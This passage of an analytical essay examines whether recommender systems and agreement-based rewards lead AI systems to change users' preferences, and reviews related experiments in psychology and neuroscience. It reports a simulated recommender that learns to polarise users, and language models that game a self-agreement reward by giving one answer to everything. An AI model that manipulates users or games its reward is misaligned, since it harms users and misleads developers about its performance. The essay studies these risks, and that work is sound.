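Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to analyze the same problem. A recommendation can affect the user's next click directly, as the designers intend. It can also change the user's interests, which then affect later clicks and therefore the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. It is "exploited" only if the system's policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later interests.

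Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a simulation in which a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users had a set probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, had a 0.4 probability of clicking on the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. Following some research on social media, they assumed that seeing content from the opposing side would make partisan users more likely to click on content from their own side.

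The recommender learned a policy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles in roughly the first quarter of its recommendations. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on but which had a polarising effect. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the recommender could not polarise in the simulation, got recommendations that suited their original interests.

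This clearly shows that a standard algorithm can learn to accept lower rewards now in order to change a user. It is weaker evidence that there was much to gain, because a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining kept leading to the polarising policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. It is also mildly encouraging, since it suggests that designers might rule out tampering without losing much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real users would respond.

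### When the reward is agreement

In these examples, the system gains because the changed person clicks more or is easier to predict. A system can also gain by changing people if its developers reward it for agreement between channels, which they might do because they believe agreement means the system has understood its users.

The video app could then get into a loop. It shows a user many short clips in the evening, and after a few weeks she has a habit of watching them. Once enough users have formed habits of varying strength, the channels agree more closely. This raises the preference model's confidence that she wants short clips, so the recommender shows her more of them and the habit gets stronger.

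To calculate the size of the incentive, suppose each week's score is engagement plus 10 times the correlation between channels. If cultivating a habit raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80, it adds 10 × 0.30 = 3 to the score. The habit-forming policy scores higher overall as long as it loses less than 3 units of engagement a week. If the habit also raises engagement, as habits often do, both parts of the score increase.

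Whether training rewards the system for forming the habit also depends on how long the team scores it. Suppose the habit takes four weeks to form, and engagement is 6 units a week below its usual level during that time and 3 units a week above it afterward. The initial loss of 24 units takes eight more weeks to recover, so training rewards forming the habit if the team scores the system over a year, but not if it scores the system over ten weeks.

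Raising the correlation by 0.30 adds 3 to the reward, whatever causes the rise. The system could make the questionnaire clearer, so that the errors shrink, or tell people that they love cooking videos, so that the channels share an error. Training will tend towards whichever method is easiest. So an agreement reward doesn't always create an influence incentive in the strict sense. If better measurement could raise the score as much as a new habit could, and at least as easily, some best-scoring policy would leave preferences alone.

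The incentive also depends on how the developers calculate agreement. When the app drew everyone towards the same liking for promoted videos, the correlation across people fell from 0.50 to 0.20 but the correlation across kinds of video rose to 0.62. If agreement had a weight of 10 in the reward, this influence would lower the reward by 3 points using the correlation across people and raise it by 1.2 using the correlation across kinds of video.

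A third version would penalise the squared difference between two channels' scores for the same person. If each score is the preference plus an error, the preference cancels out of the difference, so the system gains nothing by changing it. With error variances of 1, the average penalty is 2 both before and after preferences shift. This looks like a useful safeguard, but it needs both channels to be on the same fixed scale, which is hard to achieve with minutes and skin conductance. Dividing the scores by their current spread would restore the incentive to change preferences. The system would also still be rewarded for an error shared by both channels, which cuts the penalty from 2 to 0.8 in the cooking-video case.

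### Reporting agreement, selecting on it and training on it

If a team calculates an agreement figure only once, after the system is finished, and changes nothing as a result, no version of the system is rewarded for raising that figure.

Choosing between models on the same figure, however, can reward changing preferences even if neither model was trained to increase agreement. Suppose a team gives two versions of the app to separate groups for a month, finds correlations of 0.50 and 0.80, and keeps the second. If the second scored higher because it formed habits, the team has selected for habit formation. If the team also builds new variants from the winner each month, it is running an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues added. This effect requires people to use the versions being compared. If the team instead compares how well the models interpret one fixed set of recordings,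 made before anyone used either version, neither model can change the people in the recordings.

Using agreement as a training reward has the most direct effect, since every update can strengthen whatever behavior raised agreement. The way a team uses the measure can also change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, if a team reports agreement every month and promotes the engineers whose models score well, it is now using agreement as a selection criterion as well as reporting it.

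### Language models trained on their own agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using agreement among its own answers as the reward. They had it answer each maths problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. Although this training never used the true answers, on two of three training sets the model did about as well at its peak on new competition problems as a model trained with them.

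On the third set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Just as accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped, because the model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward, since a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply. The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to know when to stop.

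*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model's starting point. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared several models and found that majority voting improved only those with extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. A Llama model could also benefit, but only after they had trained it on worked, step-by-step reasoning.

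The closest parallel to agreement between channels is *Co-rewarding* (2025), in which the model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it each supply the reward for the other. Training with plain majority voting collapsed, with the model giving "0" as its final answer even after correct working. Cross-checking the two versions kept training stable, but only adding the rephrased questions to the training data did not. This supports the idea that agreement between different sources is harder to fake. The method makes the shortcut harder to reach, but answering "0" to both versions would still earn the full reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that safeguards of this kind reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

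Preventing a collapse may also be easier than undoing one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and was rewarded for agreeing with itself. The model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions. In some runs with a majority-vote reward, a bonus for varied answers that was large enough to prevent collapse was too small to reverse it once it had happened.

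The analogy with people has limits. Training changes a language model's answers directly, whereas a recommender has to work through a person, who may get bored, resist or leave. The researchers also noticed the collapse because maths problems have an answer key, which preferences don't. The failure would look different too, because a model that gives one answer to everything agrees with itself perfectly, whereas making users alike lowers the correlation across them. A reward for that correlation would therefore favour making users differ more. In both cases, though, agreement can be good evidence at the start of training and stop being evidence once the system has learned to produce it.

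### From an incentive to behaviour

Developers can fairly reply that a system may have an incentive to change people's preferences without acting on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same point when they distinguish learnable from exploited tampering. For a system to act on the incentive, its outputs must be able to change what people want, and training must include enough cases in which they did. The learning method must also connect the later reward with the earlier recommendations, and the system must not learn an easier way to raise its score instead.

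That connection could be hard to make when the reward is based on agreement. In a sample of 1,000 users, a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.02. A rise to 0.80 would be easy to detect, but the effect of one week's recommendations could easily be too small to distinguish from sampling error. A team that measures agreement monthly also gets only 12 figures a year, and a system that learned from those figures alone might never find the habit-forming policy.

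Because of these obstacles, an objective that rewards changing preferences isn't enough to show that a system manipulates people. The objective still matters, because the obstacles are mostly practical and tend to shrink as developers add users, data and more capable models. An outer loop that selects among versions of a system can also get around them, since it only has to copy the versions that happened to score well. Preferences can also shift by accident, so they need to be measured even when the objective doesn't reward changing them.

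### Questions to ask about a training setup

- Which signals raise the score, and had people already used the system when the developers collected them? A signal from before first use can't reflect the system's influence.
- Does the score come from users as they are at each moment? If so, a change that makes them easier to please or to predict can pay.
- How long is the horizon once retraining and model selection are included? The longest period covered by any figure that affects the next version is a better guide than the learner's stated objective.
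- Does anyone choose between versions on the basis of agreement among live users, even informally?
- How exactly do the developers calculate agreement, and what is the cheapest way to raise it? They should consider clearer questions, shared errors and the loss of awkward users as well as new habits.
- Could a policy that leaves preferences alone score just as well? In a simulator, developers can train the system twice, once with the effect of recommendations on later preferences switched off, and compare the two policies. This is the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering, and its result is only as good as the simulated users.
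- Does anything limit how far and how fast the system may change people? Kanwal and Tran propose capping both the total distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy, and the distance at any one step. The developers would then have to say which reference policy they chose and how they estimated what people would have come to want under it.

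## Checking which measures can be moved together in the laboratory

The video app can make three channels agree on a new preference only if its effect on people reaches all three. Laboratory experiments are a good place to look for effects like this because researchers choose the intervention and can make it arbitrary, such as a tone, a price label or a number unrelated to the product. If choices, brain responses and stated valuations moved together afterwards, their agreement would not be evidence that the preference existed before the intervention.

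### A tone and a button press

Cue-approach training is a highly arbitrary intervention. *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity* (Botvinik-Nezer, Salomon and Schonberg, 2019) describes a version in which hungry participants first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, knowing that they might have to buy one. They then looked at pictures of 40 of the snacks, each shown 20 times for one second. With 12 of the snacks, a tone sounded about three-quarters of a second after the picture appeared, and participants had to press a button before the picture vanished. Pressing in time earned them nothing. Afterwards they chose between snacks in pairs. They had offered similar prices for both snacks in each pair, but only one had come with the tone.

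If the training had had no effect, participants would have picked the trained snack half the time. Among the snacks they had valued highly, they picked it 59% of the time. A month later, when 27 of the 36 people came back, the figure was 56%. By then they could no longer reliably tell which snacks had come with the tone, so they were probably not just choosing what they thought the researchers wanted.

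The participants also lay in a brain scanner and looked at the snacks without choosing. Right after training, the trained high-value snacks, but not the untrained snacks, produced more activity than before in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region where activity tends to rise with the value a person places on something. So a second measure had moved in the same direction as the first. After a month, however, activity had also risen for the untrained snacks, and the rise for the trained ones was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three regions.

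The third measure, price, didn't move with the other two. When participants stated their prices again, on the same day and a month later, the changes were no different for trained and untrained snacks. These prices were the closest this study came to asking people what a snack was worth to them, though they weren't pure self-report because real money was at stake.

One possible reason is that a tiny difference can tip a choice between two equally attractive snacks, whereas a change in price has to be large enough to detect despite the noise. The training may also have changed which picture caught people's attention in the second and a half they had to choose, without changing how much they valued the snack. In the first cue-approach experiment, people did value trained snacks more highly afterwards, but *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* (Koster, Duzel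 and Dolan, 2015) attributes that increase to the choices they had made in between.

Two averages that rise together are also weaker evidence than a correlation between the measures. Right after training, the people whose choices had shifted most did not show a larger rise in ventromedial activity. A month later there was a link, but it was across snacks rather than people. Each person's response in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex had grown most for the trained snacks they chose most often. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found no such link for untrained snacks, which suggests that a passing mood did not produce it. People chose shortly after the scan, so a mood could have affected both measures, but it should have done so for untrained snacks too.

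The effect on choices is fairly robust. Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018), in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change*, ran ten experiments with 255 people, using faces, computer-generated patterns and photographs as well as snacks. Neither of the two experiments with unpleasant photographs produced a reliable change. With the other items, people chose the trained item in 52% to 70% of the pairs they had ranked highly. Both extremes came from experiments with faces, and the 70% came from the one with better pictures and more rounds of training. An unpleasant noise worked in place of the tone (58%), which counts against the idea that people simply come to associate the snack with something nice. In follow-ups after one to six months, people still chose the trained item in 57% to 67% of highly ranked pairs, but each follow-up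 had only 14 to 21 participants and tested choices and memory without a second measure of value.

Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues (2025) followed people for a year in *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*. For 56 of their 107 participants, the signal to press was a pair of asterisks. For the other 51, it was a sum of money they might win. Right after training, the odds of choosing the trained snack were 1.25 to 1 (about 56%) in the asterisk group and 1.20 to 1 (about 55%) in the money group. A month later, the effect remained only in the asterisk group. After a year, the odds in that group were 1.35 to 1 (about 57%). By then only 15 people were left in the asterisk group and 18 in the money group, so the apparent increase may only reflect who kept coming back. The difference between the groups was also not statistically significant.

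The same study searched the connections between 412 brain regions for ones whose strength tracked people's choices over the year, and found 115 such connections in the asterisk group. These may be a useful clue to how the change lasts, but they aren't a second measure of how much anyone wants a snack, because nobody could have said beforehand which connections should become stronger.

### The same wine at different prices

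In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while giving them wine. The review *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* explains that participants did not know they were tasting identical wines labelled with different retail prices. A higher price raised both the reported pleasantness of the wine and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which many researchers believe encodes experienced pleasantness.

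Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with a few additions in *How context alters value*. They recruited 54 people but could analyse only 30, mostly because the others had moved their heads too much in the scanner. Each person took 108 sips of three wines. All three cost €12 in the shops, but the screen showed prices of €3, €6 or €18. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. When the same people tasted the wines a week later without a price, the average was 5.03, so the low price had reduced ratings more than the high price had raised them.

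Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, was also higher at €18. Some of this activity predicted the ratings even after the researchers controlled for price, so brain activity and ratings converged in a sense, within one person and across sips. The statistical support is moderate, since the results held in regions the researchers picked in advance but not under a stricter correction for the whole brain.

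It is less clear what had changed. If the activity reflects pleasure, people enjoyed the wine more under the expensive label. But these regions also respond to what a person expects, and seeing "€18" could raise expectations and ratings without improving the taste. In that case, both measures would share the same error. Someone who believes that expensive wine is better would also have taken the price as information about the wine, though here that information was false. Since every wine appeared under every label, the experiment couldn't show whether people kept liking a wine after its label was removed.

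There was also no behavioural channel, because participants drank whatever came through the tube and, on half the trials, paid a tenth of the stated price whether or not they wanted the wine. Paying made no difference to the ratings.

Schmidt and colleagues had also scanned 17 of the 30 participants while they played a game for money. Those whose reward regions responded more strongly to winning also showed a larger brain response to the price labels. Some people's brains apparently react more to rewards of any kind, which matters for anyone who correlates channels across people. A discriminant check should be able to detect this.

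### When noise looks like a changed preference

Many psychologists believe that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item typically goes up and the rejected one goes down. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance. Giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, so people adjust their preferences to fit their choice. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear when no preference has changed, a problem Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*.

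For example, a woman might like album A at 6 out of 10 and album B at 8, and her liking for them never changes. Her ratings are always one point off, too high or too low with equal probability. To make the choice difficult, the researcher picks two albums she rated the same. A and B can only tie if she overrates A and underrates B, so that both get 7. She then chooses B, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her errors are still equally likely to go either way, so on average A gets 6 and B gets 8. The chosen album seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, so the researcher records a spread of two points, even though the choice caused none of it.

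As a remedy, Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the albums twice before choosing. The choice can't influence those ratings, but it still sorts the albums into the one each person likes more and the one they like less, so the two-point spread appears here as well. The effect of choosing is any additional spread among people who rate the albums, choose, and then rate them again. If their spread were 2.6 points, only 0.6 would be due to the choice.

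Izuma and Murayama simulated the standard experiment with preferences that stayed fixed. Their simulated participants still showed the spread, and more of it after difficult choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. A result can therefore match the theory in detail and still come from noise. They then combined four studies that had dealt with this problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The average in an earlier analysis of 18 studies was 0.61. The effect seems to be real, but less than half as large as previously thought.

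Defenders of the older studies reply that the artefact matters less the more random people's choices are, as *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises. This is true in the example. If the woman had tossed a coin, she would have ended up with A half the time, and the average spread would have been zero. But three studies found a clear spread even among people who chose last, so real choices between equally rated items aren't that random.

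Researchers can also make the choice random. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too fast to read, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had picked, but not to one that a computer had picked for them. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports a similar effect for faces. Randomly induced choices of a preferred face raised its rating, even after participants learned that the choices were random, while choosing the rounder face had no such effect.

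Koster and colleagues used the control order with photographs and 51 participants. The spread was significantly larger when people chose before the second rating than in the control order. The choice appeared to explain 45% of the relevant variation in ratings, but without the control it would have appeared to explain 87%. Even 45% may be too high, because a caption under each photograph during the second rating told participants what they or the computer had chosen, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match it.

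An earlier scanning study by Izuma and others suggests that choosing affects the brain too. Ratings and activity in the ventral striatum both changed more when people chose before the second rating than when they chose after it, although the change in ratings was significant only in a one-tailed test. Scanner studies need the choose-last control as much as questionnaire studies do. If the woman first gave album A a 7 because she was in the mood for it that day, a scanner would have picked up the mood as well, and both measures would fall once it passed. They would then agree on a change in preference that never happened. (If she had only misread the scale, the scanner reading would not change.) A researcher who sorted an app's videos by what users clicked would run the same risk.

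Cue-approach training avoids this problem because the researchers decided which snacks to train, and did so before anyone chose. Noise still shifted the prices participants offered the second time, which on average fell for snacks they had first valued highly and rose for snacks they had first valued little, whether or not those snacks had been paired with a tone. Without the untrained snacks for comparison, this change could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the training.

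### Orderly valuations from an arbitrary start

Valuations can also be consistent with one another when their overall level is arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two wines. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might commit them to a purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

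Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision sets a precedent. A student whose digits are 25 might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine. If she agrees to $25, she has to value the better wine at more than that, and her later answers will look as if they came from a settled preference.

Ignorance of the product can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, 132 participants heard 30 seconds of an unpleasant, high-pitched sound and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Before they named an amount, the researchers asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50. The first group wanted 40 cents on average and the second 60, although everyone had just heard the sound they were pricing.

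A discriminant check could detect an influence this broad. In the first experiment, the digits correlated at 0.42 with the prices offered for both the trackball and the chocolates. If nothing else connected the two prices, the digits alone would make them correlate at 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18. A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that people who like trackballs also tend to like chocolate.

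The replication record is mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on those of lotteries, according to the abstract that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that their results were entirely consistent with the original. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that arbitrary numbers reliably influence factual estimates, but that studies of their influence on preferences have had inconsistent results. The gap between $16 and $56 is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of an arbitrary number. Even a small effect, however, is enough to support the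 point about consistency, that people who rank products sensibly may still have taken the general level of their prices from somewhere else.

### How far the three channels have moved together

None of these interventions has moved all three channels in a single experiment.

| Intervention | Behaviour | Brain response | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and button press | 59% of choices went to trained snacks | Rose for trained snacks; after a month, for untrained ones too | No difference in stated prices |
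| Price label on wine | No choice offered | Higher at €18 than at €3 | One point higher out of nine |
| Choosing between equals | The choice was the intervention | Changed in the striatum | Changed by about 0.26 standard deviations |
| Arbitrary starting price | Not measured separately | Not measured | Higher stated prices, with mixed replications |

Only the first row contains a real failure, where researchers measured a third channel and it didn't move. The other gaps result from how researchers designed the experiments. The evidence therefore shows that moving two channels doesn't guarantee that the third will move, but leaves open whether an arbitrary intervention could produce full agreement.

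The effects are also much smaller than the shift in the earlier model, which had a variance of 3 (a standard deviation of 1.73) and raised the correlation between channels from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose that people choose between two equally valued snacks by comparing their preferences, each with an independent error of variance 1. The trained snack has to gain only about 0.32 on the same scale to win 59% of the choices. If the gain varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.32, its variance would be 0.10, and the correlation between channels would rise from 0.50 to 1.10/2.10 = 0.52. Even with 1,000 people, that rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. The strongest result with faces, 70%, would raise the correlation to about 0.61, and only if the other two channels followed people's choices.

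These figures come from a single session of training. More exposure might have a larger effect, but there is little sign of that so far. Salomon and colleagues compared experiments with 12 and 20 rounds of training and found no significant difference, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Both kinds of training lasted about 40 minutes, so we can infer little from the comparison about an app that people open every day for months.

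## Judging the evidence from recommender systems

Studies of recommenders come closer than the snack and wine experiments to the case of the woman with the video app, because people use recommenders for months and by choice. This also means that researchers control much less of what happens. How much a study can show depends on which channels the researchers measured and what, if anything, they assigned at random. Without random assignment, a difference between heavy and light users may have existed before they started using the app. With random assignment, a study can show only the effect of what the researchers assigned. For example, paying a random group to use their phones less can show how phone use affects people, but not how the algorithm that chooses their videos affects them.

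### Predicted ratings that change people's own ratings

Services that recommend films or songs often display a predicted rating next to each item. After watching or listening, users give their own rating, which developers treat as the truth when they check the prediction and train the next version of the model. This assumes that the displayed prediction didn't affect the user's rating. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review experiments, most of them their own, in which displayed predictions did affect users' ratings.

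In these experiments, researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction and compared the ratings people then gave. On a scale of one to five stars, moving the prediction by one star moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, and with both invented predictions and a real recommender's predictions that the researchers had altered. Participants who had watched a programme during the session showed the effect too, so they can't simply have forgotten how much they liked it.

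Participants spent no money when they rated items, so they may not have thought hard about their ratings. In another set of experiments, participants listened to samples of songs and could buy each song by naming a price of up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they offered by almost 20%. They saw stars and answered in cents, so they weren't just repeating the number. A developer who compared ratings with purchases might therefore find that the two agreed partly because users had seen the same predicted rating before doing either.

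It is unclear whether the participants' preferences had changed. Adomavicius and colleagues list several possible mechanisms. The prediction may put people in a favourable mood before they listen, or people may trust the system and treat its prediction as information about the song, which would change their beliefs rather than their preferences. The review also notes that hardly anyone has tested whether the effect lasts for a day, a week or a month. If it disappeared by the next morning, it would be better described as an error shared by ratings and prices than as a change in preferences. The results look more consistent than those for social security numbers and prices, perhaps because a prediction about one's own taste is more sensible to take into account.

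Developers then use the altered ratings to evaluate and retrain the recommender. Suppose a woman would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the recommender displays 4 and she gives it 3.35. The prediction was wrong by a full star but appears to be wrong by only 0.65, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is. The next version, trained on the 3.35, will also overestimate how much she likes this kind of film.

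What happens next depends on why the prediction was too high. If it was a single mistake, the loop corrects itself. The recommender displays 3.35 for the next film of the same kind, she gives that one 3.12, and the one after it gets 3.04. But the model might overestimate every time, for instance because it learns mostly from people who chose a film expecting to enjoy it. If it always adds half a star to what it has learned, the displayed predictions settle at about 0.77 stars above her real liking, and her ratings at about 0.27 above. So the loop makes a constant bias about half as large again, but it doesn't run away. (This assumes that people's ratings move by 35% of any error, whatever its size.)

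Developers can reduce the effect but may not be able to remove it while they display a rating. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of showing the prediction. Graphical displays influenced people less than numbers did, but none of the seven eliminated the bias. Lists of top recommendations without ratings produced no detectable bias. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about the video app, which plays the next clip without displaying a prediction. They are better evidence about film services and shops, and about any preference check in which people answer a questionnaire after seeing the system's prediction of what they like.

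### Paying people to use their apps less

You can't tell from a log of app use alone that an app forms habits. Someone may use an app a lot two weeks in a row because they have always liked it, or because using it in the first week made them want it more in the second. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, separated these possibilities by paying people to change their use for a while and then stopping the payments.

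About 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group of them earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. That reduction shows only that people respond to money, but the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

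The bonus was assigned randomly, so the lasting difference must come from the bonus period. The natural explanation is that a few weeks of lower use weakened people's inclination to open the apps, which implies that ordinary use had been keeping it strong. This is good evidence of habit formation but slightly weaker evidence of an induced preference shift, because some people may have wanted the apps as much as before but found other pastimes, or deleted an app and not bothered to reinstall it.

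Participants seem to have understood their habits without acting on that knowledge. They predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the bonus ended. They learned about the bonus weeks before it began, so anyone who took the habit into account had a reason to start cutting back early. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero.

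Allcott and colleagues also gave a random group the option to set daily time limits, which people usually couldn't override immediately. This group used the apps 22 minutes less per day over 12 weeks. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Someone who is happy with their screen time has no use for such a limit, so many of these people were apparently using the apps more than they wanted to on reflection.

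The abstract's figure that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from combining the two results. Removing self-control problems would cut use by 22 minutes a day at first. Lower use would then weaken the habit, and in the model the reduction eventually grows to 48 minutes, or 31%. That figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The participants had also answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys had encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time. The 19 and 12 minutes don't depend on the model, so they are safer to rely on.

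The time limits are as relevant as the habit to a check based on convergence. If an app forms a habit that its users resent, watch time will go up while their answers to "How much do you want to use this app?" may go down, so an app can change people without making the channels agree. The experiment's main estimates are also averages, so they don't show how much the habit varied between people, and the habit's effect on a correlation depends on that variation.

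People's self-reports changed in the same direction as their behaviour. Both the bonus and the limits lowered scores on a questionnaire about smartphone addiction. But some of its items are about using a phone mindlessly or for longer than intended, and scores on those items could fall simply because people were using their phones less.

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof et al., 2026) used a behavioural measure that overlaps less with the questionnaire. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort, adjusted to their own ability, in return for time on TikTok. The researchers estimated each person's general willingness to make that effort. This willingness barely correlated with scores on a common addiction questionnaire (0.01 among 95 people in one experiment and 0.04 among 235 in another). Gunschera and colleagues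 suggest that the questionnaire may measure distress or a feeling of lost control. If so, the two measures barely correlated because they measured different things, and a researcher who called both "wanting TikTok" would misread the result. An earlier study, *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2021), found that wanting to use the sites did predict how often people checked them, though liking them did not.

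The bonus experiment doesn't show how much of the habit comes from recommendations, because it changed how long people spent on their apps without changing the algorithms. Messages from friends could be responsible for some of it. Allcott and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which social media use lowered people's well-being, but this doesn't show that their wants changed, because people can want things that make them unhappy. According to Brookings (2026), a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That finding concerns the companies' design choices and responsibility, and doesn't establish how far a recommender changed what any given user wanted.

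### Cue reactivity before and after a break

Physiological studies of apps often rely on cue reactivity, the response to a reminder of something a person craves. When problem drinkers smell alcohol, for example, their heart rate and skin conductance rise. Phone researchers show people pictures of phones and of neutral objects, and measure the difference between the two responses. The method is attractive for checking preferences because people don't have to do or say anything, so it should share few errors with watch time or a questionnaire.

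Schmitgen, Henemann and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of smartphone restriction on cue-related neural activity*, scanned 25 young adults before and after 72 hours in which they used their phones as little as possible. Dolan (2025), in *Taking a break from your smartphone changes your brain, study finds*, reports that after the break, pictures of phones produced a stronger average response in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and in the anterior cingulate cortex. Yet participants, on average, reported no more craving than before.

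Everyone in the study took the break, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of a second scan alone. The researchers also didn't monitor how much participants used their phones during the three days. After the break, the response to pictures of switched-on phones, compared with switched-off ones, had fallen in several other regions. A team that looked only at this comparison might well report less interest, rather than the increased craving it would report from the reward regions alone.

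Even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would not show where the craving came from. Someone who has gone three days without bread will respond more strongly to a picture of a loaf, whether she grew up with bread or acquired the taste last month. Taking something away for a short time mostly shows how people react to missing it. Even if an app had created the desire, the response could easily rise at first, though one might expect it to fade eventually.

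Breaks changed what people reported in one study but not in another. *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits* describes an experiment with 127 people. Those who restricted their phone use for 72 hours reported more withdrawal symptoms and more fear of missing out than the control group. In the study that asked people to rate social media icons alongside dull ones, a week of reduced use changed neither craving nor the response to cues. The studies used different questionnaires, and fear of missing out is not quite the same as craving, since a person can worry about unread messages without wanting to watch videos.

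### How well cue responses match craving and use

If a strong brain response to a picture of a phone meant that someone craved their phone, people with stronger responses should report more craving. Wolf, Schmitgen and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-specific neural responses to smartphone cues in young adults*, looked for this link in 69 people. Among the 24 men, those who reported more craving had a stronger response to active phones in part of the frontal cortex. Among the 45 women, those who reported more craving had a weaker response in a different region towards the back of the brain.

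The opposite signs may be partly due to chance. With only 24 men, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. The researchers also looked for these links in regions where the men's and women's responses had differed, which is reasonable in a study of sex differences but not the best way to find a general measure of craving. A developer who wanted to use cue responses as a channel would have to decide in advance which region to use and in which direction. Otherwise, with so many regions to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with the questionnaire by chance.

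*The habitual characteristic of smart phone use under relevant cues* provides more direct evidence that cues affect use. In its experiments, people who could see a phone used it more often and for longer than people who couldn't. The researchers attribute this to ordinary habit, not necessarily to problematic use. But the experiments didn't test whether people with a stronger bodily response go on to use their phones more. The scans by Schmitgen and colleagues can't show this either, because the team didn't measure behaviour in daily life.

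### Comparing heavy and light users

Many brain studies compare people who already differ, which avoids the trouble of changing anyone's use. Zhang and Li (2025), in *How short video addiction affects risk decision-making behavior in college students*, gave 221 students a questionnaire about short-video addiction, then selected 23 from the top 27% of scores and 22 from the bottom 27%. These students earned money by inflating balloons on a screen, and lost the money for any balloon that burst. In one part of the task, pictures from a short-video app appeared before and behind the balloons. Meanwhile, sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity.

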